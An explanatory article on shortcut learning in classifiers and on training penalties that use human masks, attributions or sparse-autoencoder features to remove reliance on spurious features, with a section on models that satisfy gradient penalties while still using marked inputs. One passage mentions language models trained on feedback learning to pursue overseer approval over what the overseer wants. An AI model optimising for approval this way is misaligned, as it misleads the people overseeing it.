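# Explanation-guided and feature-level training against unwanted reliance

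## What is unwanted reliance, and why can more of the same training data fail to correct it?

Unwanted reliance occurs when a machine-learning model's output depends on evidence that its designers consider irrelevant to the task. Training rewards a model for right answers, which it can often reach in more than one way. A pneumonia detector can use the state of the lungs in an X-ray, or it can use a metal token on the scan that identifies the hospital, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers also study the problem under names such as shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues unrelated to the sums.

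Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The biographies come from a collection that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) assembled from the web for *Bias in Bios*, their study of gender bias in predicting people's occupations. With the opening sentence that names the job removed, a nurse's biography might mention patient support and weight-loss surgery. It will probably also contain the word "she", so a classifier can get the answer right from either the description of the work or the pronoun.

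Deleting pronouns and first names does not remove gender from the text, because other words also correlate with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, which hides the candidates but not the sound of their shoes.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is evidence the model is meant to use for the task, here the signs of someone's profession. A spurious feature is evidence that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, here the signs of gender. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting image classifiers, distinguishes the two causally, saying that core features determine the correct label while spurious features correlate with it because of peculiarities of the dataset.

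Which features count as spurious depends on what the designers want the model to predict. If Marks and colleagues had wanted to predict the gender of each biography's subject, they could have used the same texts with the same 0 and 1 labels, and the vocabulary of nursing would have been the spurious feature. Nothing in the dataset shows which of the two tasks they intended.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two professions and two genders make four groups, and a group label is an annotation that says which of them an example belongs to. The training set covers only half of them:

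| Group | In the training set? | "Predict the profession" | "Predict the gender" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | Yes | Right | Right |
| Female nurses | Yes | Right | Right |
| Female professors | No | Right | Wrong |
| Male nurses | No | Right | Wrong |

Average accuracy can hide a failure like the one in the lower half of the table, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) defines this as the minimum, over all groups, of the probability that the prediction equals the label. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, a classifier that predicted gender perfectly would score 50% on average and 0% on its worst group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which covers training without group annotations, treats a large gap between the two figures as a strong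 sign of reliance on spurious features. But the measure needs test examples from every group. On a test set with the same make-up as the training set, the gender classifier would score 100% on both measures.

### Why the same kind of data leaves the tie in place

Training searches for a model with a low loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Every biography in the training set describes a male professor or a female nurse, so "predict the profession" and "predict the gender" give the same outputs and have the same loss, whatever loss function the developers choose. Adding more biographies of these two kinds doesn't change this. Developers also check a model on held-out data, examples that they set aside before training, but if they pick those at random from the same collection, the two rules get the same score there too.

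Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) generalize the argument in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. For a given data source and a class of functions that training could produce, the ε-optimal set contains every function in the class whose expected loss on that source is at most a small number ε. Any two functions in the set make nearly identical predictions on examples from that source, so those examples give no reason to prefer one over the other. More data from the source eliminates rules that fit the first sample by luck, but it cannot eliminate a rule that is right about the whole source, as the gender rule is.

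There may be far more than two such rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe a toy dataset of pictures in which stars always appear in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Someone could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or, because the moons are smaller, by counting white pixels. No test on similar pictures would distinguish these rules.

Something other than the data then determines which rule the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The choice among them can depend on details as arbitrary as the random seed. But it is not always arbitrary, and Lee and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to settle on the most salient features. A handful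 of pronouns marks gender in almost any biography, while the signs of a profession are scattered over a large vocabulary, so the gender rule seems easier to learn.

Perfect correlation is the extreme case, and most datasets contain some exceptions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relied on the background would get those 56 wrong, so the training data favour using the bird instead, but only slightly. More pictures in the same proportions would help somewhat by adding exceptions, but these would still make up a tiny share of the average loss, and a large network can memorise a few exceptions while relying on the background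 everywhere else. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), a comparison of correction methods, adds that the data developers use to choose between models often have the same imbalance, so a model that relies on the background can score well there too.

Sometimes more data strengthens unwanted reliance. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the spurious feature carries information that the core features lack. Their example is the ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A doctor may have known things about the patient that no photograph shows, so the most accurate possible model of those photographs has to use the ink. More such photographs would only give stronger evidence that the ink is predictive, but the ink will be missing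 when the model sees a lesion that no doctor has judged yet.

What breaks the tie is data of a different kind. Disambiguating data are labelled examples in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well than the core feature does. Lee and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand: once someone has identified the two candidate rules, the label of a single cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. One male nurse would do the same for the biographies. (With ordinary training, which does not lay the candidates side by side, one example would do much less.)

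Such examples can be hard to find. Marks and colleagues mention tasks in which the examples of each class come from a different source, so any sign of the source also predicts the label. They also cite a worry that when language models are trained on feedback from people who cannot judge the hardest cases, "what the overseer approves of" and "what the overseer would want" may predict the reward equally well, and nobody can supply the label that would distinguish them.

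Many existing corrections start from group labels. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives each group a weight and raises it while the model's loss on that group is high, so that training concentrates on the group where the model does worst. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that this cannot help when a group is empty, because there is no loss to measure and no example to weight. For the biographies, group DRO could only balance male professors against female nurses, and the gender rule already classifies both groups perfectly.

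### Looking at how a model reaches its answer

Two models can give the same outputs but compute them differently, and the labels don't determine which computation to prefer. A person who can see the difference can make that choice. They can look for it in how the models use the input or in the numbers inside the models.

An attribution is a score for each part of the input that estimates how much that part influenced the output. If the classifier labels a biography as a nurse's, an attribution method might give "she" a score of 0.7 and "patient" a score of 0.1, which would suggest that the classifier relied mostly on the pronoun. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

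One simple attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. Suppose a model estimates the probability of cancer from a photograph of a skin lesion. If raising the blue value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the probability by 0.002, the input gradient for that value is about 0.2. High values all along an ink line would mean that the model is sensitive to the ink. Words aren't numeric values, so for text, researchers take the gradient with respect to the numbers that encode each word. In both cases, the gradient describes the effect of small changes around one particular input, and larger changes may have different effects.

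Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. When a language model processes the words "She graduated from", each layer produces hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word. These numbers may encode that the subject is a woman, but a person can rarely tell what any single number means.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller piece of machinery that makes the lists more readable. It is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

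activation ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + …

Each *v* is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Each *f* measures how much of that direction is present for the current word, and *b* is a constant. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Training pushes the sum to match the activation closely while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero, though the match is never exact. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses, this training needs no labels, only activations recorded while the original model runs on ordinary text.

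Each direction is an SAE feature, also called a latent. To find out what a feature represents, a person can read the passages in which its *f* is largest, a method that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. If a feature is active on "she" and "her" and little else, the person may call it a female-pronoun feature. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, calls a feature "interpretable" only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

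Ablating a feature means setting it to zero, or to its average over many texts, so that later layers cannot use its variation. If the female-pronoun feature is ablated, later layers receive the same amount of that feature's direction from a biography full of "she" as from one full of "he".

### Marking the input and editing the features

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a person marks the parts of an example that should not matter. These marks form a mask, which for a biography might cover "she" and the first name. In text work, annotators often do the reverse and mark the words that justify the label, which together form a rationale. Training then includes an explanation penalty, a term in the loss that grows when the model's attributions disagree with the human marks. *Right for the Right Reasons* penalizes large input gradients inside the mask. A model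 that relies on profession can keep those gradients small without losing accuracy, while a model that is sensitive to "she" is penalized, so the loss favors the first model even when both fit the labels equally well.

Marks and colleagues intervene inside the model with a procedure called SHIFT. They first compute which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's decisions on the training biographies. A person then inspects each of these features and ablates the ones that seem irrelevant to the task. Unlike someone drawing a mask, who must already know what to cover, this person doesn't need to suspect gender beforehand and only has to recognise it when inspecting the features.

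The penalty acts on an attribution and ablation acts on particular directions, so neither acts on the reliance itself. A model could have a gradient close to zero at the pronoun and still change its answer when someone replaces "she" with "he", because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and this replacement is not small. After ablation, information about gender might still reach the output through a feature that the person misread, a feature too minor to make the list, or the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Hidden reliance is unwanted reliance that persists while the explanation or measure used in training no longer shows it. It may be worse than visible reliance, because developers lose the sign that would have warned them. Developers using either approach therefore need to establish whether the human judgment has removed the model's reliance on the spurious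 feature or only hidden it.

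## How are marks on irrelevant input turned into a training penalty?

A label gives a model the right answer but no reason for it. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by calling out whenever one passes under a bridge. The boy concludes that sports cars are red cars. A teacher would normally add that the colour doesn't matter, and a mask adds similar information to a training set by marking which parts of the input are irrelevant. To affect training, this information has to be part of the loss.

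### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms, which they call "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular":

loss = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *j* over the input values, such as the pixels of an image. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. yₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. The term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

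The middle term is the explanation penalty. The mask Aₙⱼ equals 1 where a person has judged input *j* irrelevant for example *n*, and 0 everywhere else. The penalty multiplies this mask by the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes, then squares the result so that positive and negative gradients count equally. λ₁ sets the penalty's weight relative to the other terms. If nobody marks anything, A is all zeros and training proceeds as usual. If A is all ones, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every input, which can improve generalization without any human judgment.

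A model with two classes and one spurious input shows what the penalty measures. Suppose that the model is logistic, that it gives class 1 the probability *p*, and that the spurious input has weight *w*. The summed log-probability is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and its gradient on the spurious input is

(1 − *p*)*w* − *pw* = (1 − 2*p*)*w*

With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 2, the gradient is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56 before weighting. A second model might reach the same 0.9 from core features alone, with *w* = 0, and have no penalty. If class 1 is correct, both models have a cross-entropy of about 0.105, so only the penalty favors the second model.

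Another weakness of the formula is that the penalty is zero at *p* = 0.5, whatever *w* is. With *w* = 20, raising the spurious input by 0.1 would move the probability from 50% to 88%, yet the penalty is still zero. The same happens with more classes when the model gives them all equal probability. Training pushes most examples away from equal probabilities, so this may matter little in practice, but it is one of several ways a model can have a low penalty and still use the marked region.

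Ross and colleagues also tried using the log-probability of the predicted class alone instead of summing over the classes. This worked about as well but was slightly less stable, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the boundary between classes.

### Why shrink gradients, and by how much?

The gradient on irrelevant evidence should be zero on every example, and that is the target Ross and colleagues chose. A person who knows which evidence is relevant could instead reward large gradients there, but nobody knows how large they should be. In the logistic model, the gradient of the probability itself is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. For a core feature with *w* = 2, this is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. A small gradient on relevant evidence can therefore mean that the model is confident, not that it neglects the evidence.

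They also considered deleting the marked inputs, but people draw masks imprecisely, and deletion would remove any core evidence inside them. A penalty keeps that evidence in the input but increases the loss when the model relies on it. They did not want a single list of irrelevant inputs for the whole dataset, because a pixel that shows background in one photograph may show the object in another.

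Developers normally choose a weight like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data share the spurious correlation, this may favour a weight too small to have any effect. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are roughly the same size. In the logistic example, that would be a λ₁ of about 0.04. In most of their experiments it was 1,000, because the squared gradients were much smaller.

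Test accuracy was highest in this range of weights, and missing the range by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the cross-entropy had little effect on training, and the model did no better than guessing. The rule was confirmed using test data without the misleading correlation, so a developer who lacks such data has to trust it.

### The first experiments

The toy colour dataset contains two classes of 5×5-pixel images, and either of two rules is enough to tell the classes apart perfectly. In class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Neither is true in class 2. The network learned the corner rule every time Ross and colleagues restarted training without a mask. When they used a mask to mark the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

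The switch took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the dataset. Training processed the data in batches of 256 images, and 50 masked examples were enough when every batch included some. If 50 are scattered at random, many batches contain none, and the penalty is absent from those steps. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a penalty can also reduce reliance without ending it.

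Decoy MNIST adds a small grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that reached 96% test accuracy without any squares reached only 55% when trained with the misleading squares, although its training accuracy was 99.6%. With the squares masked, it matched the accuracy of the network trained without them.

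For Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues combined four flower measurements with thirty tumour measurements, so that either set predicted the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with those four inputs masked, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Masks can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the toy images, masking everything except the corners brought accuracy to 95% with fewer than 100 examples, while training without a mask needed almost 10,000. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy on small datasets, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn. Blocking an easy rule may therefore mean that a model needs more data to learn the rule its designers want.

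These results show that a correct mask can determine which features a network relies on when the labels alone do not. The test was favourable, however, because the researchers had planted the spurious features themselves, so they knew exactly where the features were and could generate perfect masks without extra work. The squares in Decoy MNIST also sit in the corners, away from the digits, so the network loses nothing useful by ignoring them.

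### Finding another explanation without marks

When nobody knows in advance what to mark, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called "find another explanation". They first train a network as usual and compute its input gradients on the training set. They then mark the inputs with the largest gradients, often those at least 67% as large as the maximum, and use these marks as the mask for training a new network, which has to fit the labels some other way. They add the inputs with the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert then compares the resulting networks and picks the one with the best explanations.

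On the toy images, the first two networks learned the two rules, and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored accuracy to the level reached by training without decoys, but by the last round some networks had started using the grey squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable between rounds.

Lee and colleagues also choose among several rules that fit the data, but they use a few disambiguating labels, whereas here an expert chooses by looking at attributions. The expert is essential because the automatic mask covers whatever the previous network used. If that network relied on the core feature, the next round will push training away from it.

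### Changing what the penalty acts on

Later researchers kept the structure of this loss but changed its middle term. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write the general form as a prediction error plus a weighted explanation error. The variants differ in how they compute the explanation and in whether they discourage wrong reasons or encourage right ones.

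Training follows the gradient of the loss, so a loss that already contains a gradient must be differentiated twice, which takes extra time and memory. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition. For a group of inputs, such as the pixels of a patch, contextual decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that comes from everything else. In the last layer, β is the group's contribution to the class score. The paper's method, CDEP, penalizes the distance between β and a target, which is zero for irrelevant patches. The split is computed along with the network's output, so training needs to differentiate only once.

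Because β is computed for a group of inputs, CDEP can also treat single pixels differently from shapes. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are inverted at test time. No mask can separate the two features, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of individual pixels, which carry colour but no shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so CDEP helped, but 31% is still poor for recognising digits. On Decoy MNIST, where a mask can isolate the spurious feature, the input-gradient penalty did slightly better than CDEP, with 99.0% against 97.2%.

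Another test of CDEP used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half the benign images contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. The masks came from a rule that looked for regions unlike typical light skin in colour, rather than being drawn by hand. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers a model finds with how often its cancer predictions are right, from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing the training images with patches gave 0.59, so the penalty was only slightly better than deletion. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but that comparison is weak because memory limits forced small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

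The target can also be nonzero. In a dataset for predicting reoffending, Rieger and colleagues encouraged a model to give race and its interactions *more* importance, so that it could account for differences between racial groups, such as age. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the share it wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 39%. Hiding race from the model reduced the share only to 44%. Deleting pronouns from the biographies likewise did not remove gender.

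**Grad-CAM** builds a heatmap from an image network's feature maps, which are grids of activations that each respond to a learned pattern at different places in the picture. It averages the gradient of a class score over each map, weights the maps by these averages, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Because the heatmap is based on patterns rather than individual pixels, penalizing it inside the mask targets larger structures. However, the heatmap is coarse and has to be enlarged to fit the image, which makes it unclear exactly which pixels matter.

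**Influence functions** estimate how a small change to a training example would carry through training into the model's predictions. Penalising them targets what the model learned from the marked region as well as how it responds to that region now. Computing them already requires second derivatives, and training must then differentiate the penalty too. Friedrich and colleagues found them slow and hard to optimise, and had to cap the loss to stop the gradients from exploding.

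**Rankings.** In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, but it can often do so from the wording alone. Asked what colour the bananas are, it may answer "yellow" without using the picture. The model needs the question even though it contains the spurious evidence, so it makes sense to encourage the model to use the right part of the image. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this with maps showing which parts of a blurred picture people sharpened to answer the question.

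HINT compares only how people and the model order parts of the input by importance, so no one has to specify how large a relevant gradient should be. Suppose people consider the bananas more important than the market stall, but the model's gradients are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall. The pair is in the wrong order, so the loss grows by the difference, 0.3. Pairs in the right order add nothing to the loss.

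Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. With human maps for about 6% of the training data, accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, while accuracy on counting questions fell slightly. The model's ranking of image regions still agreed only weakly with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. A later section examines whether the human maps caused the improvement.

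Many such models compute attention weights, which determine how much of each image region they pass on to later layers. In the same experiments, training these weights to match the human maps left accuracy at 39.37%, because later layers could still ignore the image. When Selvaraju and colleagues hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights. Penalising an explanation that has little to do with the output can therefore correct the explanation without changing the model's behaviour.

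Drawing a box around an object is much quicker than tracing its outline. But a box around a bird also contains some background, so losses that push attributions to be uniformly high inside the marked area also push attribution onto that background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) proposes an energy loss, which is the negative of the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the positive attributions add up to 6 inside and 4 outside, the loss is −0.6. Moving attribution into the box lowers the loss regardless of where in the box it goes, so attribution can concentrate on the bird.

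The fraction also stays the same if every attribution shrinks by half, so a model can't improve its score just by becoming less sensitive to everything. Rao and colleagues report that guidance still helped when the boxes were rough or when as few as 1% of the training images had them. A small number of boxes also improved generalization on a version of Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicts the bird during training.

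**Directions inside the network.** Some spurious features have no location. If a hospital's scanner makes all its images brighter, there is nothing for a person to draw around. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, move the penalty to the network's internal activations. They collect examples with and without the artifact, estimate the direction **h** in which it shifts the activations **a**, and penalize the gradient of the output *f* along that direction:

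penalty = (∇ₐ *f* · **h**)²

Suppose an artifact raises one activation by 3 and another by 4, which gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). If the output's gradient on these two activations is (1, −0.75), the dot product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The output depends on both activations, but the artifact's effects on it cancel, so there is no penalty.

The penalty then depends on estimating **h** correctly. A common method is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of examples and use its weights as the direction. But the direction that best separates the sets may differ from the average shift between them. In tests with planted artifacts, Dreyer and colleagues found that such directions had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the true average shift, an angle of more than 53 degrees. A simpler estimate, based on how each activation varies with the presence of the artifact, scored above 0.9.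 They also freeze the layers up to the one they penalize, because otherwise training could change the direction that represents the artifact.

In heatmaps, the input-gradient penalty reduced attention to a timestamp and to shirt collars but tended to fail on changed brightness and on a nearly invisible signal spread over the image. The penalty along **h** worked more reliably on all four artifacts. It needs no masks, only a label for whether the artifact is present in each collected example. That label and the class together identify the example's group, so the method reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for group labels. An older method in the same family holds the activation along **h** at its average for clean examples, which is very close to ablating an SAE feature.

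### Six methods on the same images

The results of these papers are hard to compare because each used its own datasets and settings. Friedrich and colleagues tested five penalties and counterexamples, a method that adds copies of the training images with the marked region replaced by random values. They used Decoy MNIST, a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing in place of digits, and ISIC photographs of skin lesions. The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy on the digits when the mask covered an arbitrary area containing no decoy and no part of the digit. A method whose benefit depends on what the mask covers should gain nothing from such a mask.

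| Method | Digits (%) | Clothing (%) | Skin lesions (%) | Arbitrary mask, digits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | – |
| Input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | −4.2 |
| Influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | +0.3 |

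Without decoys, the same networks scored 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing. The original input-gradient penalty matched both figures, and none of its more elaborate successors was clearly better. On the digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points with a meaningless mask and 18.2 with a correct one, which suggests that most of its benefit there did not come from the human marks. HINT failed on clothing with full masks but gained 21 points when the masks covered only half of each item, which is hard to explain. The comparison also replaced HINT's ranking with a squared difference between heatmap and mask, so it does not directly test the original method.

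The gradient penalty worked almost as well on the digits with half of each decoy marked as with all of it marked, and a few dozen masked examples were enough. Counterexamples were needed in much larger numbers. The penalty also worked on a network that had come to rely on the decoys after 50 epochs (passes through the data) of training, but CDEP and influence functions did not correct the network in that test.

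On the skin lesion images, however, no method improved accuracy, even though the test set excluded images with the known patches. Heatmaps from a network trained to ignore the patches highlighted dark image corners, another possible spurious feature that nobody had marked. Training a model to ignore one spurious feature may still let it rely on another.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the decoy region each explanation still highlighted. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced this from 23% to 0% for input gradients, from 39% to 13% for Grad-CAM, and from 60% to 32% for LIME, which hides pieces of the input and records how the output changes. The improvement carried over to measures that training had not used, but it was proportionally largest on input gradients, which training had optimised, so a zero on that measure is weak evidence that no reliance remains.

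### Penalties in 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to avoid drawing masks by hand. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) build on the common practice of making additional training images by combining or editing existing ones. The program that makes such an image has a record of where each pixel came from, and this record can serve as a mask.

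One technique, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. If a picture of a sparrow contains a rectangle from a picture of a gull, the score for "sparrow" should not depend on the rectangle, and the score for "gull" should not depend on anything outside it. With *M* equal to 1 on the sparrow picture's pixels and 0 on the rectangle, the penalty is

‖(1 − *M*) ∇*f*(sparrow) + *M* ∇*f*(gull)‖²

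The two parts cover different pixels, so neither can cancel the other. In a second version, an image generator follows a text prompt to edit a photograph without changing the main object. Comparing the photograph before and after shows which pixels changed, and the penalty applies to the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to those pixels.

These penalties use the raw class score instead of log-probabilities. In the logistic example, the gradient of the score on the spurious input is *w*, so with *w* = 2 the penalty is 4 at any value of *p* and no longer vanishes at *p* = 0.5. Training still has to differentiate twice. For CutMix, this raised memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes, but the network needed 15 epochs instead of 50, and total training time fell from 1.9 hours to 0.6.

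On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 62.2% accuracy, adding edited images raised it to 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7%. These are averages, so they don't show how the model did on its worst group. Gains were much smaller where background was less of a problem, at 0.3 points on a general bird dataset and 0.9 on wildlife photographs.

Nagano and colleagues also ran the control on which CDEP had done poorly. In a task where the model locates birds, CutMix alone scored 62.3% and the penalty with the correct mask scored 65.1%. A random mask gave 60.5%, and penalizing the whole image gave 61.1%. The benefit therefore came from the position of the mask and not from smaller gradients in general. Enlarging or shrinking the marked object's area by up to 30% lowered the classification score by less than one point.

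This method still depends on human judgment, because whoever writes the prompt decides that the background should change. The mask consists of the pixels that the generator altered, so any part of the background it left unchanged is not penalized.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, replace the mask with a second classifier. One network learns the label, such as a dog's breed, while the other learns the spurious feature, such as the type of background. For each image, the method computes a Grad-CAM map from each network and adds a penalty that grows as the two maps become more alike. The background network's map serves as a mask that changes during training. Treating the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants avoids differentiating twice, but running two networks still roughly doubles the training time.

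Their most striking result is on a hard version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which the pairings of breed and background change between training and test. Worst-group accuracy was 66.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs, against 54.4% for Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO. The difference was smaller on Waterbirds, at 87.5% against 86.0%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, the best versions only matched group DRO, and on an easier version of Spawrious group DRO did better.

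It is unclear how much of the worst-group accuracy Medina and colleagues report comes from the penalty, because they also draw training batches equally from all available groups. Without this balancing, the method mostly failed. In preliminary tests on Waterbirds, the version that compares maps by cosine similarity had a worst-group accuracy of 86% with balanced batches and 18% with random ones. Balanced batches can reduce unwanted reliance by themselves, and the experiments do not include ordinary training with balanced batches, which would show what the penalty adds. The nearest comparison is Group DRO, which also used balanced batches.

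CelebA also shows a limit that eX2L shares with every location-based method. Hair is evidence of both blondness and gender, so a model that uses the right pixels will still overlap with the gender classifier. Medina and colleagues found that strict pixel-by-pixel comparison did worse on CelebA than measures that tolerate some overlap. eX2L needs no masks, but it does need a group label for every training image.

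## Can a model satisfy the gradient penalty and still use the marked region?

A model can satisfy the gradient penalty and still use the marked region because the penalty rewards only local insensitivity, meaning that small changes to that region of a training example barely affect the output. Designers want global independence, where the output stays the same whatever the region contains.

Suppose that a spurious input *s* is always 0 or 1 in the training data, like the absence or presence of a coloured patch, and that a model adds this amount to the score for one class:

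*c*(3*s*² − 2*s*³)

The expression is 0 at *s* = 0 and *c* at *s* = 1, so adding the patch raises the score by *c*. Its gradient is 6*cs*(1 − *s*), which is zero at both values. If *c* is 4 and the core features contribute −2 to the score, a logistic model gives the class a probability of 12% without the patch. With the patch, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. The patch reverses the prediction, yet the explanation penalty is zero on every training example, however large its weight λ₁.

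The curve is steep between the two values. At *s* = 0.5 the gradient is 1.5*c*, or 6 in this example. No training image contains half a patch, so the penalty never includes that gradient, but a developer who checked the model at *s* = 0.5 would find the reliance.

An ordinary network can do the same thing. Many networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough:

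2*c* · ReLU(*s* − 0.25) − 2*c* · ReLU(*s* − 0.75)

This function is flat up to *s* = 0.25, rises by *c* and is flat again from 0.75 onwards.

Ross and colleagues knew about this limit and suggested calling input gradients "first-order explanations". They preferred gradients to perturbations (deliberate changes to the input) because perturbations require someone to decide what should replace the marked evidence in each kind of data.

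Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that training can produce a model that satisfies the gradient penalty and still uses the marked region. They trained a small network on points with two coordinates, of which only the horizontal one was relevant. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical near every training point, as it should be, but it curved between them, so changing only a point's vertical coordinate could change its predicted class. The boundary became straight only after they added strong weight decay, a term in the loss that keeps the parameters small.

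### When does a zero gradient limit the reliance?

Heo and colleagues explain this result with two theorems about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's length scales set how much each input has to change before the function is likely to change much, so long length scales make smooth functions more probable.

In their setting, *x*₁ is the core feature and *x*₂ the spurious one. Each has a length scale θ, and 1/θ² has an average of α/β, so a small α/β means smooth functions. They fit the process to the training labels and also require the gradient with respect to *x*₂ to be zero at every training example. Theorem 1 describes what happens to the fitted function *f* when *x*₂ increases by δ:

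*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + δ) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(*x*₁²*x*₂⁶ + δ*x*₁²*x*₂⁵)

Here Θ(…) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The bound contains the factor α/β, so the change can be large even when the gradient is zero at every training example, unless the function is very smooth.

This is a lower bound, and a small lower bound does not guarantee a small change. The factors inside Θ also depend on the labels and can be negative. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty needs smoothness than that smoothness is enough.

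A neural network has no separate length scale for each input. Developers can make it smoother with weight decay, but this also limits how sharply the output can respond to core features. Heo and colleagues call this loss of useful sensitivity over-smoothing. In an appendix, they extend the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Even if the gradient on the spurious inputs is zero at a training example, their bound on how much the output can change grows with the squared size of the weights and with the distance the input moves from that example. A unit that is off at the training example contributes nothing to the gradient there, but it may switch on as the input moves away.

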